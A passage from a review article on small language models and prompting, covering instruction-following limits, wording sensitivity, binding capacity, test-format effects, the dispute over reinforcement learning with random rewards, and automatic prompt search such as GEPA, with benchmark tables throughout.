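Extra parameters may add very little at larger sizes. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 requirements per prompt. Llama 3.1 70B met all of them in 11.6% of prompts, and the 405-billion-parameter version did so in 12.4%. Planning before writing did not help. Checking the answer afterwards or taking the best of five attempts let models handle only one or two more requirements. Rules about structure, such as an exact number of paragraphs, lost reliability twice as fast as rules about words.

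Lists of instructions can be much longer when each instruction is simpler. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark in which a model must write a business report that includes from 10 to 500 specified words. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its GPT-4.1 models, but it presents mini and nano as the smaller versions.

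| Model | Words included, of 10 (%) | Of 100 (%) | Of 500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 95.4 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100.0 | 80.0 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 94.0 | 51.6 | 16.2 |

The three models are almost equal with ten words and far apart with 100, so a test with a short prompt can miss the difference. Age matters too, since the older GPT-4o included only 49.0% of 100 words, far fewer than GPT-4.1 mini. These scores are out of date, as Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a 2026 rerun in which frontier models did about ten times better than those of a year before. Neither test included a small open model.

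The number of instructions a model can follow depends on the task. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, gave GPT-4o mini rules that each replaced one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could follow 37 or 38 rules and still make 95% of the replacements correctly. In the test by Harada and colleagues, the larger GPT-4o followed only 89% of its instructions when given five.

Part of the difficulty is finding the instructions again. Kutomanov's review describes an experiment with long conversations in which repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22 points. In another experiment, models had to write texts containing a list of words. GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B more often included words from early in the list, while Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B more often included late ones. Repeating the most important rules just before the answer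 is therefore an easy thing to try with a small model.

### Small changes in wording

A model may follow an instruction in one wording but not in another. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote nine variants of each IFEval prompt. Each variant rephrased the prompt, added a harmless extra requirement, or changed a detail such as the word count. A model passed only if it succeeded on the original and all nine variants. The last column below shows what the score would be if success on each version were independent of success on the others.

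| Model | Original passed (%) | All ten passed (%) | All ten, if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 22.2 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3 | 61.6 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 71.0 | 44 |
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 78.4 | 66 |

Dong and colleagues emphasize the relative drop, which is 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B and 18.3% for GPT-5. This comparison overstates the small model's sensitivity to wording, because passing all ten prompts is much harder for any model that passes a single prompt only 58% of the time. Qwen3-0.6B passes all ten far more often than it would if its attempts were independent, so it must handle some requirements reliably and fail others in almost any wording.

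Small changes in wording can still affect how well a small model follows instructions. Qwen3-8B's success changed noticeably when the requested length went from "at most 600" words to "at most 610". A researcher who tries one wording on a small model and sees no gain has therefore learned little about whether the strategy works. Generating several answers and rejecting the bad ones can make up for much of this unreliability. When Dong and colleagues did this, Qwen3-4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B.

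### What instruction tuning changed

At first, instruction tuning seemed to work only for large models. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues instruction-tuned Google's LaMDA models on more than 60 tasks. The 137-billion-parameter model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 zero-shot on 20 of 25 tasks of kinds it had not been trained on. At 8 billion parameters and below, the same training lowered scores on unfamiliar tasks. Wei, Bosma and colleagues suggested that learning the training tasks had used up the smaller models' capacity.

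The FLAN result suggests that small models can't follow new instructions because of their size, but later training recipes contradict that explanation. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on answers written by people and then on human ratings. According to Kutomanov's review, people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This does not directly overturn the FLAN result, because preference ratings don't measure accuracy on unfamiliar tasks.

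*Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Chung, Hou and colleagues, 2022) is a closer test. Instruction tuning on about 1,800 tasks, some with worked solutions, improved models from 80 million parameters upwards. The 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 rose from about chance to 52% on MMLU, which was not among the training tasks. Instruction tuning can clearly work below 8 billion parameters, though the number and variety of tasks may not be the whole explanation, because the architecture also differed from LaMDA's.

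### How many pairings a model can recall

Following a prompt also requires keeping track of which value belongs to which item. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured this with a recall test. The prompt lists K pairs, each a name and a one-word task, followed by irrelevant text and a question about the task for one of the names. The model is right if it gives the correct word the highest probability among all the possible task words.

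Recall falls as K grows. Capacity, written K₅₀, is the number of pairs at which recall is halfway between the model's level with one pair and chance, which is 4%. For a model with N parameters, the fitted relationship is

K₅₀ = c × N^0.82,

where c is a constant. Doubling the parameters thus raises capacity by about 77%, and ten times the parameters gives 6.6 times the capacity. The fitted line puts K₅₀ at about 11 pairs for a 1-billion-parameter model and 27 for one with 3 billion.

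In this fit, size accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of capacity (R² = 0.73). The fit uses only 11 models from four families, all with 3 billion parameters or fewer. Eight of them belong to the OPT and Pythia families, from 2022 and 2023. A twelfth model, OLMo-2-1B, did too well for the test to measure its capacity. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25, which includes 1, so capacity could also be proportional to size.

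A second set of measurements covers 30 models of up to 12 billion parameters, with a coarser scale that stops at 24 pairs. It shows how much training matters:

| Family | Parameters | Capacity (pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 3, 10, 24 or more, 16 |

Pythia's capacity hardly changes as its size grows 29-fold, and Qwen2.5 3B has a far higher capacity than Pythia 12B. Median capacity was 3 pairs for models with older training recipes and 16 for newer ones. The two sets of measurements also differ for some models. OPT-1.3B has a capacity of 10 pairs in one and 38 in the other, although both define capacity by the same halfway point. The exponent of 0.82 is therefore best read as a description of a few small, mostly old models, not as a way to predict the capacity of a current 8-billion-parameter model.

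K₅₀ is also far above the number of pairs that a model can recall reliably. If recall is rescaled so that the single-pair level is 1 and chance is 0, the number of pairs at which it falls to q is

K_q = K₅₀ × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β),

where β is how steeply the curve falls. Ravulapalli and Chadha found values of β from 0.5 to 1.8. With β = 1, a model with a K₅₀ of 27 drops below 90% at only 3 pairs. A small model might therefore mix up the entries of quite a short table or list of rules.

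Instruction tuning did not change binding capacity in the one model family where Ravulapalli and Chadha tested it. OLMo-2 7B had a capacity of 16 pairs as a base model and after each of three stages of further training. Such training may teach a model what to do with an instruction without improving its recall of what the prompt contains. Nobody has yet shown that a higher binding capacity leads to a larger prompting gain, which would require measuring both on the same models.

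### Recognizing a task and learning one

Worked examples can help by showing the model which familiar task to do, such as judging whether a film review is positive, or by teaching it a rule it did not have. In ordinary few-shot prompting, both lead to the same right answers, so we cannot tell from an ordinary score which way the examples helped.

Flipping the labels can show whether a model learns the rule from the examples or only recognizes the task. Every enthusiastic review in the prompt is labeled "negative" and every hostile one "positive". A model that learns the rule should reverse its answer on a new review, while one that only recognizes the task will answer as usual. If the researcher scores the answers against the normal labels, a score well below 50% means the model has followed the examples.

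Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this test on GPT-3, PaLM and related models in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. As the share of flipped labels rose, the small models mostly kept giving the usual answers, while the largest models' accuracy, measured against the usual labels, fell well below 50%. Instruction-tuned versions of PaLM followed the flipped labels less than the base models did. Instruction tuning seems to have strengthened the models' reliance on the labels' usual meanings more than their ability to learn from examples.

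Flipped labels contradict associations a model learned in training, so a small model might fail because those associations are strong, not because it cannot learn the new rule. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, removed that conflict. In one condition they gave the examples random labels, which still show the model what the task is but give it no rule to learn. In another they replaced the labels with meaningless symbols, so the model could answer correctly only by learning which symbol went with which kind of text. Scores with random labels were above chance but barely improved with model size or more examples, while scores with symbols improved with both.

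Together, these results suggest that examples mainly helped small models of that generation recognize tasks they had already learned. If so, few-shot prompts would help them with familiar tasks but do little for unfamiliar ones. Large models may not learn much from examples of familiar tasks either, as Cheng and colleagues' results with garbled math examples suggested. Both label experiments used classification tasks, so they do not show whether small models can learn a multi-step method from examples.

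### Shortening the prompt

If long prompts are a burden for small models, shorter ones should help them most. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, tested this as part of a framework for running small models as agents, systems that use tools such as a calculator or web search over several steps. Before the model receives a prompt, the framework makes five changes:

- It swaps wordy phrases for short ones, such as "in order to" for "to".
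- It splits sentences of more than 20 words at a conjunction.
- It deletes repeated sentences and polite phrases.
- It turns instructions into bullet points.
- It cuts off whatever still exceeds a length limit.

Models under 1 billion parameters get at most 512 tokens and one worked example, while those with 3 to 7 billion get at most 2,048 tokens and three examples. On average, the changes removed 57% of the prompt.

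To measure the effect, Srivastava and colleagues switched off this component and left the rest of the framework running. These are average scores over 13 tests of mathematics, reasoning, memory and tool use:

| Qwen2.5 model | Without prompt changes (%) | With them (%) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 36.2 | 47.4 | +11.2 | 18% |
| 7B | 54.2 | 63.1 | +8.9 | 19% |
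| 32B | 68.5 | 71.0 | +2.4 | 8% |

The two smaller models gain more than the largest by either measure, so the 32-billion-parameter model's higher starting score does not explain the difference. This is one of the clearest cases of a prompting strategy that favors small models. Something other than the small model prepares the prompt, as when GPT-4o wrote the instructions for Llama 3.1 8B.

But the results do not show that length was the problem. Removing the component also removes the bullet points and split sentences, either of which might account for the gain. The framework also shortens prompts more for smaller models, so the treatment differs somewhat across the three rows. A test that changed only the length, by the same proportion for every model, would settle both points.

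A separate test on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, also provides evidence that extra text can harm small models. The model either answered directly or worked within LangChain, an agent framework that searched for related questions and answers and supplied them to the model.

| Qwen2.5 model | Question alone (%) | With LangChain (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 67.2 | 59.1 | −8.1 |
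| 3B | 79.3 | 74.5 | −4.8 |
| 7B | 83.8 | 87.0 | +3.2 |
| 14B | 89.0 | 91.1 | +2.1 |
| 32B | 92.9 | 93.3 | +0.4 |

The two smallest models lose accuracy and the other three gain. Srivastava and colleagues found that small models sometimes switched from a right answer to a wrong one after a search, so the added text misled them on questions they could already answer. Their framework, which filters the search results, raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 78.3%, which suggests that a small model can use outside information when there is less irrelevant text around it.

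### Poor instruction-following or poor skill?

A model can score low under a complicated prompt because it can't do the task or because it doesn't follow the instructions. To separate these causes, *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) tested five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models. Each model was asked for the right answer to a question, then asked the same question with an instruction to choose a wrong option, give the opposite sentiment or double the result. The failure rate is the share of correctly answered questions on which the model repeated its normal answer despite the instruction.

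| Qwen3.5 model | Reading test, normal accuracy (%) | Reading test, failure rate (%) | Film reviews, normal accuracy (%) | Film reviews, failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 70.2 | 95.7 | 82.5 | 93.6 |
| 2B | 81.1 | 98.0 | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| 4B | 90.6 | 80.7 | 89.1 | 36.8 |
| 9B | 92.8 | 25.1 | 90.4 | 49.9 |
| 27B | 95.0 | 4.2 | 92.0 | 8.6 |

On film reviews, normal accuracy differs by less than 10 points between the smallest and largest models, but the failure rate differs by 85 points, so a lack of skill at judging sentiment cannot explain the difference in failures. This is the strongest evidence that instruction-following improves with size separately from skill at the task itself, and it comes from recent models with a shared training recipe.

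This result may not measure obedience alone. Farajidizaji and Raina switched off the models' built-in reasoning and took the answer to these questions from the first token, so a model had to find the right answer and reverse it without writing out any steps. Small models may have lacked the skill to combine the two steps, and a CoT prompt might have helped. The arithmetic version also counts any number other than the original answer as following the instruction, even if it is a miscalculation.

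The wording of the instruction also made a large difference for models of intermediate size. On a set of financial news sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57% over three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so it must have nearly always followed at least one wording and nearly always failed to follow another. The 0.8-billion-parameter model failed with all three wordings on the same test.

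Harada and colleagues also separated the two abilities, by adding up to six style rules to programming problems. As the rules increased, the share of programs that worked stayed fairly stable, while the share that also obeyed every rule fell sharply. But extra requirements can also lower the task score. Kutomanov's review describes a model whose accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93% to 27% when the prompt also set requirements for the form of the answer. Someone who saw only the 27% would have thought the model was bad at arithmetic.

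The recall test passes the same check because it compares each model with its own performance on a single pair, which 11 of the 12 models recalled at least 92% of the time. IFEval scores do not pass, because a model can fail to write exactly 400 words if it ignores the limit or if it can't count as it writes.

None of these experiments measured whether models that follow instructions better gain more from CoT. Better instruction-following does not necessarily increase the gain. The small Qwen2.5-Coder model followed the request to think step by step and solved fewer problems, while the DeepSeek model of similar size barely responded to the request and solved almost as many as without it.

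## Can a low score hide an ability the small model has?

A low score can hide an ability, most often in small or lightly trained models. Every test adds difficulties, such as understanding the question or giving the answer in the expected format, and a weak model may fail on those even if it has the ability being tested. If the answer format keeps a model's score at chance, the score won't show any gain from prompting either. But some test formats overstate a model's ability by giving it credit for answers it would almost never write.

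### Task demands

Developmental psychologists call such difficulties task demands. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, well before they can talk, so a test that required speech would suggest that they knew no words. Not everything that makes a test harder is a task demand. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, but turning the same sum into a story adds a task demand, because the child also has to understand the story.

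Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether task demands hurt small models more than large ones. They tested 13 open base models: five Pythia models from 1 to 12 billion parameters, OLMo 1B and 7B, Gemma 2B and 7B, Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B, and Mistral 7B. They measured four abilities, each with a harder and an easier form of test:

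| Ability | Material | Harder form | Easier form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Grids of digits that follow a pattern | Write the next digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Reflective reasoning | Questions with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer |
| Word prediction | LAMBADA passages without their last word | Ask which word comes next | Read off the probability of the right word |
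| Grammar | Pairs of sentences, one of them ungrammatical | Ask which is more grammatical | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

One grammar item pairs "Rachelle had bought that chair" with "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the easier form, the researcher calculates the probability the model assigns to each sentence, without asking it a question, and the model passes if the first is more probable. For example, it passes if it gives "chair" a probability of 2% after "Rachelle had bought that" and "chairs" 0.01%. In the harder form, the prompt numbers the two sentences and asks for the number of the more grammatical one. The model then has to interpret the question, compare the sentences and link the better one to its number. Hu and Frank asked about each pair in both orders, so a model that always picks "1" scores 50%.

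The gap between the two forms was larger for smaller models. The effect of size was statistically significant for analogies (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and grammar (p = 0.046), where p is the probability of an effect at least this strong if size made no difference to the gap. Reflective reasoning showed the same trend, but it was not significant. The Pythia models were an exception, with a fairly constant gap at all sizes on both reasoning tasks and on grammar. Hu and Frank suspect this is because the Pythia models were trained on less data, about 207 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion or more for OLMo, Gemma and Llama 2.

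More training had a similar effect to larger size. Hu and Frank tested OLMo 7B on analogies and word prediction at ten points in its training. Both abilities showed up earlier on the easier form of each test, and the gap between scores on the easier and harder forms narrowed as training went on.

The grammar and word prediction results are better evidence of hidden ability than the reasoning results, because guessing affects the two reasoning formats differently. A model with no reasoning ability scores about 50% when it chooses between two answers and close to 0% when it has to write one. Weak models would therefore show a large gap between the formats even if they had no hidden ability. In the grammar test, guessing gives a score of 50% in both forms. A model that scores well above 50% in the easier form and 50% in the harder one must have some grammatical ability that the harder form doesn't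 detect.

The study is a limited guide to current small models because all 13 models it tested were base models, and instruction tuning may shrink the gap. Hu and Frank also used only one wording for each question about language, but an earlier study by Hu and Levy found similar results with three wordings in English and Chinese.

A model that fails to understand a task can also appear to lack memory. In an n-back test, a standard test of working memory, the subject has to recall the item that came n steps earlier in a sequence. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) found that all the models it tested scored nearly perfectly with n = 1, but the weakest group of models scored 20% or less with n = 2 and n = 3. The study then compared the probabilities that one model from each group assigned to continuations that fitted the 1-, 2- and 3-back tasks. It concluded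 that the model from the weakest group had failed to understand the task, not run out of memory.

### Answer letters and answer texts

Multiple-choice benchmarks can require a model to link its answer to a letter, and this task demand affects many published scores of small models. Suppose the question is what Earth's core is mainly made of, and the options are A. basalt, B. iron, C. magma and D. quartz. With letter scoring, the model sees all four options and must give "B" the highest probability to be marked correct. With text scoring, it sees only the question, and the researcher compares the probabilities it gives to "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" as answers. A model may know that the answer is iron but be unable to link it to the letter B.

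Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, compared the two methods on 15 open base models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, the school science test, the eight weakest models scored near chance with answer letters but above chance with answer texts. Size was not the only factor, since StableLM2 1.6B got its best score there (50.6%) with letters, while Falcon 7B and MPT 7B, over four times as large, did better with texts.

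Stronger models do much better with letters. Gu and colleagues collected these ARC-Challenge scores, some from other publications:

| Model | Text scoring (%) | Letter scoring (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1 | 53.7 | +0.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4 | 67.6 | +8.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2 | 78.6 | +18.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.0 | 93.7 | +24.7 |

The choice of method changes how far apart the models seem. Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B are almost level with text scoring and 11 points apart with letters. Showing the options changes the prompt, and it helps stronger models more, probably because they can compare the options. Text scoring can't handle an option such as "none of the above".

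Text scoring has another weakness, which is that some answers are more probable than others whatever the question. One correction divides the answer's probability after the question by its probability without it:

score(a) = ln(P(a | question) / P(a | "Answer:")).

In an invented example, a model gives "magma" a probability of 3% and "iron" 2% after the question, but 0.06% and 0.01% without it. The question makes "magma" 50 times more probable and "iron" 200 times more probable. The correction compares these increases, so it changes the model's answer from "magma" to "iron", which is right. Gu and colleagues use this correction for three of their ten benchmarks, where the answers often contain unusual words.

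The letter format may also explain part of the threshold on MMLU that Du and colleagues found. Gu and colleagues note that researchers almost always score MMLU by letters. When they followed one 7-billion-parameter OLMo model through training, its letter score stayed at chance until the model had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its text score was informative before then.

OLMES, the testing standard that Gu and colleagues proposed, scores every model both ways and keeps the better result. Ai2 later applied the same rule to its OLMo 2 models (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). On a test the size of ARC-Challenge (1,172 questions), keeping the better score biases the result by less than a point.

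### Templates, answer extraction and output limits

A chat template is a set of special markers that shows a model where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Developers use one during instruction tuning, so an instruction-tuned model expects to see it. A base model may not, and the wrong template can ruin its score. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested two base models from Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's family for mathematics, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

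| Template | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 template | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's chat template | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| None | 61.8 | 69.0 |

The smaller model leads by 21 points with the R1 template, but trails by 18 with Qwen's template and by 7 without a template. Anyone who used just one of these prompts could draw the wrong conclusion about the effect of size. The study suggests that these base models do best without a template because their pretraining included plain questions followed by answers.

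Instruction-tuned models, by contrast, need their chat template. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models of about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters with a math prompt inside the model's chat template, with the template alone, and with neither. Leaving out the template lowered scores, particularly for instruction-tuned models.

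Strict answer extraction can also hide right answers, as it did for Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often a program could read Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 with five prompts. The last column shows the score divided by the share of readable answers, assuming unreadable answers were counted as wrong.

| Prompt | Score (%) | Readable answers (%) | Correct among readable (%) |
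|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 78.9 | 63 |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1 | 77 |
| Prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2 | 85.4 | 74 |
| Prompt from Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6 | 93.1 | 66 |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1 | 82 |

Better extraction might raise the default prompt's score by up to 13 points, if the unreadable answers were right as often as the readable ones. But it can't explain all the differences between prompts, because the "Math Problem:" prompt raises the score while producing fewer readable answers. The best prompt was Latin filler text, though Shao and colleagues add that other random text did not always help. A model this sensitive can gain from a new prompt for reasons unrelated to what the prompt asks for.

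Short output limits lower scores most for models that write long reasoning. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower limits reduced the scores of three reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and that answers close to the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong. The earlier evaluations they reviewed used limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. A higher limit would not correct every long answer, because even among finished answers, longer ones were wrong more often.

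### The dispute over reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a model's answers and rewards the correct ones. In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether this training had improved small open models or had only made up for poor prompts.

Shao and colleagues replaced the correct rewards with progressively worse ones. One rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often, one rewarded wrong answers, one rewarded any answer in a box, and one was assigned at random. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.4% to 78.5% with correct rewards and to 70.8% with random ones. Llama and OLMo 2 models usually gained little from the bad rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues suggested that the training brought out useful kinds of reasoning that the Qwen models had already learned.

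Shao and colleagues' main example was reasoning in code. Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and 28.0% of the others. After the training, it wrote code in more than 90% of its answers. Shao and colleagues then produced much of the same improvement without training, by making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

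| Model | Gain (points) | Plain prompt (%) | Answer begins with the Python sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | −21.6 | 36.8 | 15.2 |

For the 7-billion-parameter math model, adding this sentence to the prompt raises the score by 15.0 points, and training with random rewards raises it by 21.4. The smaller math model gains even more from the sentence, both in points and in the share of errors removed (38% versus 30%). The sentence greatly lowers the scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, which reason less well in code or don't use code at all. Among these models, the effect of the prompt depends much more on training than on size.

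In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers with scores published by Qwen and by Hochlehnert and colleagues. They argued that low starting scores in most of the papers made it unclear how much the training had added, and that in several cases the trained model did worse than the original model when the original was properly tested. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before reinforcement learning, while Shao and colleagues had reported 49.4% in *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers.

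The table recalculates the gains from the higher baseline and from the 69.0% that the model scored with no template.

| Reward | Score after training (%) | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% | Gain over 69.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5 | +29.1 | +14.2 | +9.5 |
| Most common answer | 76.5 | +27.1 | +12.2 | +7.5 |
| Wrong answers | 73.5 | +24.1 | +9.2 | +4.5 |
| Random | 70.8 | +21.4 | +6.5 | +1.8 |
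| Any boxed answer | 63.2 | +13.8 | −1.1 | −5.8 |

Measured against the highest baseline, the gain from random rewards is within sampling error, while correct rewards still add almost 10 points. But these recalculated gains compare scores from different test set-ups. A better prompt might also have raised the trained model's score, which would make the true gain larger than the gain in the table.

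Shao and colleagues repeated the training with each of their five prompts, which partly answers this objection. With the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts, the untrained model scored between 49.4% and 63.2%, but the trained models all scored about the same. A better prompt therefore mostly raised the starting score and shrank the gain. In a revised abstract from February 2026, they keep the 21.4-point figure but write that such gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

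Shao and colleagues thought that training with bad rewards brought out what the model could already do. Chandak and colleagues thought that a standard prompt and careful scoring could bring out much of that ability without training. Despite their dispute, both views imply that the 49.4% score was far below the model's real ability.

Some of the gains from reinforcement learning remain when measured against a better baseline. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested three models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. The models scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, well above the 64.3% baseline but below the 82.9% of Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. The results were worse for models that had already learned to write long reasoning before reinforcement learning. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests for their 1.5-billion-parameter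 models, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR, another model of that size, did improve.

### Hidden ability or remembered answers?

A higher score on a familiar test may come from memory instead of reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a test written after the models' release. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the apparent gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly returned it to the level it had already reached without a template, and interpreted this as recall of memorized answers. If that is right, the low starting score hid an ability that came partly from knowing the test.

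Memory may not be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a partly trained OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, neither of which could teach it mathematics. When an instruction to solve a math problem came before the random tokens, the model's score on separate problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The initial score understated what the model could do with very little help, though part of the gain may have come from learning the answer format.

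According to *Checking the Checkers*, it is still unclear why random rewards work. Memory is one possible explanation. Another is that the training algorithm limits each change to the model in a way that favors habits the model already has, such as writing code. A third is that strong models improve under almost any reward.

### Choosing is not producing

An easier test form can also overstate what a model can do in practice. In one of Hu and Frank's reflective reasoning questions, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. In the easier form, a model passes if it assigns a higher probability to $1.50 than to $3, even if some third answer is far more probable than either.

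Hu and Frank report that the small models in the experiment slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but preferred other, unusual answers much more strongly. The larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. A small model could therefore outscore a large one on this test even though it would rarely write the right answer.

The wrong options also affect how easy it is to choose. Hu and Frank cite a study by West and colleagues in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing them, possibly because the wrong options had been designed to be misleading. Neither choosing nor producing is always easier, and a score on questions with weak wrong options is little evidence of whether a model could answer unaided.

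A model's preference for the right answer is more useful when someone can check its answers. Suppose a small model writes "$1.50" 6% of the time, "$3" 4% of the time and something else otherwise. A user who asks once will almost always get a wrong answer. But if the user can recognize the right answer and takes 16 independent samples, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.94¹⁶, or 63%. A safety evaluator therefore has reason to take a high score in the easier form seriously, even when the model's usual answer is wrong.

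## Can prompts found by search or training close the gap?

Most prompting strategies were designed with large models in mind, so small models may gain less because the prompts don't suit them. Automatic methods can test this by fitting the prompt to a particular model. Results so far suggest that poorly suited prompts are only part of the explanation. A fitted prompt sometimes raises a small model's score a great deal, mostly when the starting prompt was vague or the model was giving answers in the wrong form. But larger models often gain as much or more from prompts fitted to them.

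### How automatic prompt search works

Prompt search needs a task with a scoring rule, some examples with known answers, and two roles for language models. The target model does the task, and the writer model proposes prompts for it. One model can play both roles. Most methods follow the same loop:

1. The writer proposes a prompt.
2. The target answers a set of examples with that prompt, and a program scores the answers.
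3. The writer sees the scores, and in some methods the failed answers too, and revises the prompt.
4. The loop repeats until the budget runs out. The program then keeps the prompt with the best score on held-out examples, which the writer has not seen.

As with any choice among several prompts, a fair measurement of the gain needs a further, fresh set of examples.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced one of the best-known methods in *GEPA* (2025). GEPA's writer receives full transcripts of the target's attempts on three examples, with written feedback such as a compiler's error message or a list of documents the target failed to find. It uses these to identify what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same three examples, GEPA scores it on the whole held-out set and adds it to a pool.

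To choose which prompt to revise next, GEPA keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one held-out example, drops those that another prompt matches or beats on every example, and picks among the rest at random, favoring prompts that lead on many examples. GEPA can therefore build on a prompt that is mediocre overall but solves a problem no other prompt solves. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the prompt with the highest average score.

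### GEPA on two models

Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA on Qwen3 8B and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, and had each model write its own prompts. They also trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times and training makes the better answers more likely.

| Task | Qwen3 8B, start (%) | GEPA gain | GRPO gain | GPT-4.1 mini, start (%) | GEPA gain |
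|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.3 | +20.0 | +1.0 | 38.0 | +31.0 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for a claim) | 35.3 | +17.0 | +3.3 | 46.3 | +5.3 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without revealing private details) | 80.8 | +11.0 | +5.8 | 78.6 | +15.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | +1.7 | −1.0 | 47.8 | +4.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | +4.7 | +10.7 | 49.3 | +10.0 |
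| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | +3.3 | +2.6 | 58.2 | +5.9 |
| Average | 45.2 | +9.6 | +3.7 | 53.0 | +12.2 |

An 8-billion-parameter model can clearly gain from a prompt found by search. But GPT-4.1 mini gains more on five of the six tasks, and the searched prompts remove a larger share of its errors on average (26% versus 18%), so the gap between the two models grows from 7.8 to 10.4 points. GPT-4.1 mini is the stronger model, but its size is unknown, so this may not be a comparison of a smaller model with a larger one.

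Most of Qwen's gain comes from the first three tasks, where the model is part of a multi-step system. The starting prompt for one step of HotpotQA told the model only to produce a query from a question and a summary. The prompt GEPA found for GPT-4.1 mini explains that this query is for a second search and should look for what the first search missed. A person could have written that, so part of the gain comes from replacing an uninformative prompt with a good description of the task. On the mathematics tests, where the problem is clear from the start, Qwen gains less than 5 points.

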